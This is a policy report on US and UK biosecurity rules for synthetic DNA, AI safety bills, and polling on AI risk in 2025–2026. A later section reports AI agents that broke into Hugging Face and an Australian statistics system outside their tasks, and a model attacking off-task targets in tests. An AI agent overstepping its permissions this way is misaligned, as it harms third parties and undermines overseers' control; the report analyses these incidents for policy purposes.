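The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen sequences and verify customers. It called for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on sellers' assurances. It also proposed that DNA companies share information about possibly malicious customers, and that government experts test frontier models for national-security risks.

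The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 without a new framework. In June 2026 Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, to ask where it was. Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order. He asked whether the government should regulate AI in biology to prevent new biological weapons, what further powers the office needed from Congress, and whether Congress should create a new agency. He requested answers by 17 July.

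The delay left DNA companies unsure which rules to prepare for. The federal screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026, from looking for sequences that resemble known threats to looking for sequences with a dangerous function. The new test is better in principle, because a harmful sequence may not resemble any known threat, but it is harder to apply. Eleven days before the change was due, Ram reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply the test.

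Another part of the May 2025 order produced results sooner. On 20 July 2026 the science office approved a policy that ends federal funding for certain high-risk experiments. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it replaces Biden's 2024 policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The new policy covers AI only partly. It applies when researchers use a computer to design a more dangerous pathogen and then plan to make it. It generally doesn't apply to the computer work alone, or to developing the software, unless the project involves a country or organisation that the government considers a concern.

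This distinction protects a lot of harmless research, since a design that nobody builds can't infect anyone. However, a design file is easy to copy, and whoever uses it may not receive federal money. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the science office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

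### The open letter of June 2026

While the administration's framework was overdue, the Institute for Progress and the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both think tanks, organised a letter asking Congress to act instead. They published it on the night of 3 June 2026. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The congressional biotechnology commission that had played down the risk from language models in 2024 counted 69 signatories that week (NSCEB, 2026), and more people signed later.

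The full text, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asks for a law with three main duties:

- sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of the machines that produce them, should check requests for dangerous sequences
- they should verify that customers are legitimate before shipping
- sellers should record orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check

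The signatories also argue that buyers who know about the records will be less likely to misuse what they order. That is plausible for someone who hopes to escape punishment, but a record won't deter an attacker who doesn't expect to survive.

The executives wrote that AI systems outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but they called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and saw only "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers would erode. Many readers will have seen a stronger claim in the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which said the executives were warning Congress that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons".

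The list of signatories is perhaps more informative than the argument. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that restrictions on models prevent misuse, signed alongside Amodei, who wants compulsory tests. Other signatories included Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote the 2023 article on the MIT classroom exercise; David Relman, the microbiologist who had found one AI company's safeguards insufficient; and the heads of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Ansa.

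The letter doesn't ask Congress to impose any duties on AI developers, such as testing their models, blocking dangerous questions or checking who their users are, although the leaders of five large developers signed it. The signatories didn't explain this directly, but they stressed that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which reprinted the text, introduced screening as "both pro-AI and pro-safety". Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". A demand for duties on developers would not have fit any of these descriptions, and signatories such as Kapoor would probably not have signed a letter that included one.

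A less charitable explanation is that the AI companies asked Congress to regulate another industry. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in screening because it places little burden on AI development and most of the burden on DNA companies. A sceptic could say that AI companies are passing on the cost of a risk that their own products increase.

The sceptic's version has two weaknesses. DNA companies had wanted binding rules for their own reasons and weren't victims of the proposal. Anthropic also published a separate proposal the same month that would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. So at least one company wasn't offering screening as a substitute for rules on itself. Still, a company that signed the letter and made no such proposal would have gained a reputation for responsibility while giving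 up almost nothing.

Screening does not replace safeguards on models, because the two act at different points. Screening may stop someone who used a downloaded model without safeguards, but it cannot stop someone who never places an order. A chatbot that refuses to explain a procedure may stop that person. Screening also does not address chemical weapons, cyberattacks or shootings.

### The bills in Congress

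A Senate bill along these lines already existed at the time of the letter. Republican Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as its other sponsor. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require all gene-synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. It would also require the government to review its overlapping biosecurity powers and fix the gaps. Biosecurity tools would be tested at a new site at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

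The bill exempts products that are clearly harmless. OpenAI endorsed it. ChinaTalk also describes a narrower House bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat.

Despite this support, the bill did not pass quickly. The letter had asked Congress to act "this session", but in November the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, urged sponsors to merge the House and Senate texts and aim for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors who followed this advice would have to introduce the merged text as a new bill.

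States could act in the meantime. A California bill, AB 1864, proposes similar duties there. Gammack welcomes it but worries about a patchwork of state rules. AI companies make the same objection to state laws on models, but it is stronger for DNA sales because a customer can easily order from a company in another state.

### The federal rules of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* details the policy's requirements. The government will phase them in over 340 days, with full effect in October 2027.

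| Who | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Institutions with federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers |
| Suppliers that want certification | Screen orders with software that NIST has verified, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Makers of benchtop machines that want certification | Sell machines that refuse any job the verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
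| NIST | Write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers and their software |
| Suppliers with only private customers | Nothing |
| Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding | Nothing |
| AI developers | Nothing directly |

Benchtop machines let a laboratory print its own DNA, so no seller of finished DNA sees what is being made. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, and the new policy also controls their use after sale.

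The larger change is in enforcement. Under the old framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now test them by posing as a malicious customer or trying to defeat their software. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so falsely claiming to comply could be expensive.

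Like the Biden-era requirement, these penalties apply only to people who want federal money. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found nothing in it that requires suppliers with both federally funded and private customers to screen the private ones. Some probably will anyway, because running two systems is awkward. Esvelt hopes the policy will push the industry toward screening all orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science.

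The rules may be more useful against a trained person inside a respectable institution, who would have to get past the new checks when ordering synthetic DNA through a funded laboratory. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He didn't need synthetic DNA, but the case shows that an attacker can come from inside such an institution.

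Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy but identified gaps in it. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who had signed the June letter, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and covers new benchtop machines but not those already in use, which manufacturers may buy back but don't have to. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

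The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says the November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but "not necessarily" on developers of AI models or biological design tools. It also finds that the United States still has no overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, except one covering a list of specific agents and toxins. The November policy doesn't change that, and a later president could revise it, as Trump replaced Biden's framework.

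### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain already had guidance for sellers and buyers of synthetic DNA, and in October 2026 it added a lab meant to use AI for biological defence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would be useful whether an outbreak was deliberate, accidental or natural.

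The government is contributing £100 million in cash, and the companies are contributing up to £200 million in products and services. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits pay for the use of a company's own models, so the lab can't spend them on salaries, laboratory equipment or a competitor's software. They also probably cost the companies less than their face value, because a company can supply its own product for less than it charges.

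The lab therefore depends on the companies less for cash, and more for tools, than a two-thirds share suggests. If its systems for detecting outbreaks run on two companies' models, it may find it hard to switch to others when the credits run out. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will also offer models or expertise, which gives the lab some choice.

The Cabinet Office says the lab will be an "independent, non-profit organisation" with a scientific advisory committee, but in October it had not yet published details of the committee. The lab's initial aims don't include evaluating its sponsors' models, which is the AI Security Institute's job, so the most obvious conflict of interest doesn't arise yet. A less obvious one could arise because the lab's scientists will be well placed to tell ministers whether frontier models have made biological attacks easier, and two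 of the companies with the most at stake in the answer will supply the lab with tools. The government could reduce this risk by publishing its agreements with the companies and guaranteeing that the lab can publish findings they dislike.

### China and the limits of national rules

A country that screens its own DNA sellers is still at risk from people who order DNA from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. The estimate counts companies rather than sales, but even a small supplier can fill a dangerous order. China's leading AI models are also more often open, which makes their safeguards less effective. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have also done worse at keeping dangerous biology out of their models' answers.

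The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists the risk that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain the knowledge to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is close to the concern about non-experts in Biden's order, and more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed. But the framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own.

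International agreements have also become more specific. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. China didn't sign. The signatories planned to work on thresholds for such risks, but the agreement didn't require any government to enforce them.

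ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China discuss synthesis screening in their AI talks. It is a good candidate because an epidemic would hurt both countries, and neither government would have to slow its AI companies or reveal much about its models. Checking that the other country's companies do the screening would be difficult, though probably easier than checking how it trains its models.

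Hopkins describes how American screening standards could spread abroad without a treaty. If foreign companies had to screen orders to sell in the United States, many would adopt American standards to keep selling there. The Senate bill could create that pressure for all American sales, while the November policy creates it only for sales to buyers with federal funding. Even then, a foreign company could screen only its American orders.

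## Unauthorised AI agents and the political debate of late 2026

Synthesis screening is meant to stop people from buying synthetic DNA to do harm. Until 2026, public debate was mostly about such people, and legislators tended to treat loss of control over AI as a problem for later. That changed in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their own agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

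### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) reported that some people saw this as a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

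Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its models too. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) notes that the early cases at both companies happened during cybersecurity tests, where such incidents are more likely. A case in Australia was more surprising because the task had nothing to do with hacking. In June, an OpenAI agent looking up healthcare spending got into non-public files of the country's Medicare statistics service and wrote files of its own there.

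OpenAI noticed this only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, as Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. Richard Marles, the defence minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had not reached any individual's medical data. Both were probably right, since Marles was describing the damage, while Albanese was also objecting to how long OpenAI took to report the incident.

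OpenAI later said agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise caused problems had affected dozens of third parties, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. By early December, no public report appeared to attribute a death to any such intrusion, though that is not an official finding that nobody died. The best-documented cases involved software and statistics, and nobody's treatment or safety seems to have depended on them.

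On 1 September, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety rules and a first for the company. The rating measures what a model is able to do. The intrusions raised a separate concern, because the agents acted without being told to. A very capable model that keeps to its task is mainly dangerous when people misuse it, and a model that strays from its task can't do much damage if it is weak.

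There is some evidence that Astra combined both problems. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it hadn't reliably stayed within its tasks.

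### From a break-in to mass deaths

For an intrusion like the Australian one to kill more than 50 people, the number in the American state laws, several other things would have to be true:

- the system controls something that keeps people alive, such as hospital equipment, water treatment or electricity
- the agent changes or disables it, and doesn't just read files
- staff can't switch to backups or manual methods in time
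- the failure affects enough people at once
- nobody stops the agent first

The Medicare service doesn't meet the first condition, because it publishes statistics. The agent wrote files, so it went slightly further than reading. OpenAI took about two months to notice, which is the least reassuring detail. People would notice a failing hospital much sooner, but they might need a long time to trace the failure to an AI agent.

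An invented example gives a sense of the scale required. Suppose that 3 in 100 hospital patients normally die during their stay, and that a computer outage raises this to 4 in 100. In a hospital with 400 patients, that would mean 4 extra deaths. It would take 13 such hospitals to pass the threshold:

$$13 \times 400 \times (0.04 - 0.03) = 52$$

On these figures, an attack on one hospital would fall far short, but an attack on a supplier that many hospitals share might not. The deaths would also be hard to attribute, because 156 of the 208 patients who died would have died anyway. The chance that the outage had killed any particular one of the 208 would be only 25%.

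The death toll probably depends more on how long the outage lasts than on how sophisticated the break-in was. A power cut of a few hours would kill few people, but one lasting weeks could kill a great many. An outage ends when engineers restore the system, whereas a disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped.

Someone who wanted to kill people could make the first two conditions much more likely by choosing a hospital or a water plant and trying to disable it. The Critical rating is more relevant to this kind of attack than the intrusions are. It is also closer to the concerns of Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. On 18 November they wrote to Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force, warning that AI was making it easier to find and exploit software flaws while the country's defences were "not keeping pace". They asked for better defensive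 AI tools and strong security standards for agents.

Their letter arrived during a run of computer failures that halted US air travel and disrupted some banking services. The day before, the country's top homeland security official had said that the recent outages came from ageing computer systems and had no connection to cyberattacks. If so, they are a reason not to assume that AI caused a large failure, though they also suggest that some important systems are already fragile.

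Health-care organisations seem to have a more ordinary concern about unauthorised agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) presents them mainly as a threat to personal information. Hospitals have good reason to worry about data leaks, but these are very different from failures that kill patients.

People who connect the incidents with mass death are mostly thinking of future systems. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called rogue agents "harbingers" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Stuart Russell, who testified alongside Amodei in 2023, goes further in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He says the companies are telling everyone there is a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human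 abilities, and he compares this to Russian roulette. The same article quotes Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That estimate covers far more than cyberattacks and isn't an estimate of deaths.

The 2026 incidents bear on the *International AI Safety Report*'s three requirements for a severe loss of control. They are fairly good evidence that agents sometimes overstep their permissions and that companies give them enough access for this to matter. They are much weaker evidence that agents could keep people from regaining control, since the companies could apparently still stop the agents after finding them.

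The columnist in The Irish Times thinks the term "rogue AI" misplaces the blame, because people at OpenAI chose the agent's task and limits. The columnist compares blaming the agent to blaming a bullet for a shooting. This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. If companies keep failing to set adequate limits, there is more reason for concern. The comparison is also imperfect because a bullet doesn't look for another route when something blocks it. Loris Degioanni, who founded the cybersecurity company Sysdig, told Live Science that people set the goals and provide the means, but that agents "ultimately decide how they'll get there".

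### Calls to slow development

A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

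The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress by an unpredictable amount. Faster progress would leave less time to discover problems like the Australian intrusion before the next model was in use. The signatories asked only for the means to slow development, so people who disagreed about whether to slow it could all sign.

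The calls became more direct in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he presumably gave up money. That is decent evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators alone need not slow a company much, but coordination would, and it requires other companies to take part.

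Geoffrey Hinton briefed Congress on the warnings, and on 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. The warning had broadened since 2023, when Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee and called risks to humanity as a whole too distant for policy to address easily.

Trump rejected slowing down AI development. At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes his view that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. This is a serious argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one against an agreement both countries could verify. It hardly applies to audits or incident reports, which needn't delay a model by much.

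After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The channel could be useful if an agent from one country broke into a system in the other, since the victim might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack by a government. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

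### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would mainly risk its reputation and the president's displeasure.

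Like the Illinois law, the accord calls for outside audits. Without that law's rules on auditors' independence and on publishing their reports, a company could choose a lenient auditor, and the public might never learn what the auditor found.

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other problems.

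The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", which sounds like a response to cases such as Australia's. But they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it's unclear what they would do to a company that reported late.

The companies agreed to deadlines for their promises when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The deadlines are tight, and outsiders can at least check whether a company has named an auditor.

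The administration was also calmer than some of its own specialists about a newer cyber risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade encryption standards. At the December meeting, officials and the companies said the discoveries didn't pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because replacing encryption takes a long time and has to start before attackers can break it.

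### Sanders's ban and Van Hollen's demands

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing a model to the public.

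Sanders said that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. In December he called for treating AI development as a national emergency. He argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue.

Deciding what to ban is difficult. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A court might decide that some models already on sale qualify. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to "uplift" the design of CBRN weapons. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't rule out that their products would help novices with biological weapons, so unless the final text sets a minimum amount of uplift, the ban could cover products that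 millions of people use.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The group Irreplaceable instead started a campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development.

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called for action on both the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. In a video described in CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*, he demanded a plan from the new Congress's first day for "the very urgent matter of bioweapons and cyberattacks". He also wanted companies held liable when a model gets onto the internet by itself, and said Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Van Hollen was then challenging Chuck Schumer to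 lead the Senate Democrats, and Schumer won on 1 December.

### Bills awaiting the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. By then, several members had turned the general demand for action into detailed proposals:

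| Proposal | Main sponsors | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security Department |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (D) | Disclose risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents | Federal regulator |
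| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Pass independent evaluation and get approval before release | Federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Admit government evaluators and meet federal safety standards | Commerce Secretary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Pause advanced development; never build superintelligence | New AI department |

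Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI says the Australian intrusion also happened during an internal evaluation, so the bill might not cover that either.

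The system must also have cost over $100 million in computing to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million the year before. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model could be exempt in its first year, however dangerous it was. The bill is strict about the systems it covers. A company could owe up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it ignored an emergency order, so the penalty for a single day could exceed California's maximum for an entire violation.

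The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. LawAI reports that Trahan supported that draft because of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), uses California's thresholds for casualties and damage but adds a cyber category to the four CBRN ones. The new category could close a gap in the state laws, which probably don't cover a person who shuts down a hospital by following a model's instructions.

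That version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since revised the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), he still hoped in November that a bill from the summer would pass before the new Congress began on 3 January. That bill would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

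Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, a description that seems to fit the 2026 intrusions well. It would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and to require human oversight of AI research. Of the other bills in the table, only Sanders's would give the government such direct control over the pace of development.

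Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies wouldn't face most of the requirements until September 2028. That is a long delay for a bill responding to rapid progress, but the government would need time to hire evaluators who understand the models.

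Other proposals are either much weaker or much stronger. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want federal standards for using agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that these would be voluntary. A bill responding to "Pacing the Frontier" would have CAISI track how far AI systems can improve themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants to require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her plan is still a framework and doesn't define "AI company".

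Democrats couldn't pass any of this easily even with their new majorities. They would usually need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join the Democrats. A ban on superintelligence almost certainly wouldn't attract that many, but a modest bill on audits and incident reports might, especially since the companies have already promised Trump they will hire auditors.

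Democrats also still disagreed among themselves in early December. AP reports that lawmakers hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee.

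## What surveys show about public concern, 2018 to 2026

Several of the bills awaiting the new Congress contain popular ideas. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is less clear which dangers they had in mind, because pollsters have often asked about human extinction and whether AI does more harm than good, but rarely about someone using a chatbot to make a weapon.

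The table lists the main American surveys in order of date. Quotation marks show the pollster's own words.

| Pollster | Field dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | 573 of 2,000 adults, weighted | How likely AI is to cause widespread harm globally within 10 years | 28% said over 60% likely |
| GovAI | 2018 | 778 of the same 2,000 | How likely failures of critical AI systems are to affect many Americans within 10 years | 37% said over 60% likely |
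| YouGov | Early 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned, 19% very |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% concerned, 18% very |
| YouGov | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% concerned |
| Demand Progress | 6–11 September 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | Whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing CBRN weapons or blackmailing users | 63% yes, 17% no |
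| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Reported 7 October 2025 | Adults | How likely foreign governments are to attack the US with AI within 20 years | Nearly 90% at least somewhat likely, 43% very |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens, probability panel | What effect AI will have on the US over 10 years | 42% negative, 17% positive |
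| Quinnipiac | Published 30 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives | 55% more harm |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
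| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Adults | Whether people worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults, online | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry they haven't |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
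| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Chapman University | Published October 2026 | Adults | What people are afraid of, from a long list | AI's effect on politics ranked third |

The samples differ in quality. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, whereas a probability panel starts with people drawn at random. Pollsters then weight the answers to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts this cost at a factor of 1.68, so the margin of error for its 1,330 people is

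$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.68}{1330}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

Politico's margin of 2.2 points matches the formula's result for 2,064 people without any such factor. With Annenberg's factor, it would be 2.8 points. The increase hardly matters for a result like 63%, but it matters for small differences between groups. No margin of error covers the possibility that people who join online panels feel differently about technology from people who don't.

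### What has changed since 2018

GovAI, a research organisation, asked each respondent about five of 15 global risks. AI ranked near the bottom, according to GovAI's *Appendix B*, which gives the full questionnaire. It reports that 28% of respondents thought widespread harm from AI was more than 60% likely, compared with 62% for large cyberattacks and 33% for the use of weapons of mass destruction. The share who expected the harm to be severe or catastrophic was 35% for AI, the lowest for any of the 15 risks.

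In its 2018 survey, GovAI treated AI, synthetic biology and weapons of mass destruction as separate risks and didn't ask whether AI could help someone make such a weapon. This fits specialist thinking at the time, since Brundage and colleagues also left AI-assisted bioweapons out of their scenarios that year.

In its question about critical AI systems, GovAI first told respondents that some people worry failures of these systems "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die". But it then asked only whether the problem would affect large numbers of people, which a long power cut would do. The 37% who thought this likely weren't necessarily predicting hundreds of millions of deaths.

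YouGov, a polling company, has asked several times how concerned people are that AI could end the human race. In early 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in November, if the figures in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) are listed in the usual order, from most to least concerned. By the end of 2024, it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs.

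The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance. It happened while models were improving quickly, so concern doesn't simply follow what AI can do. Perhaps ChatGPT's novelty and the warnings of 2023 alarmed people, who then calmed down when nothing terrible happened. Concern rose again during 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

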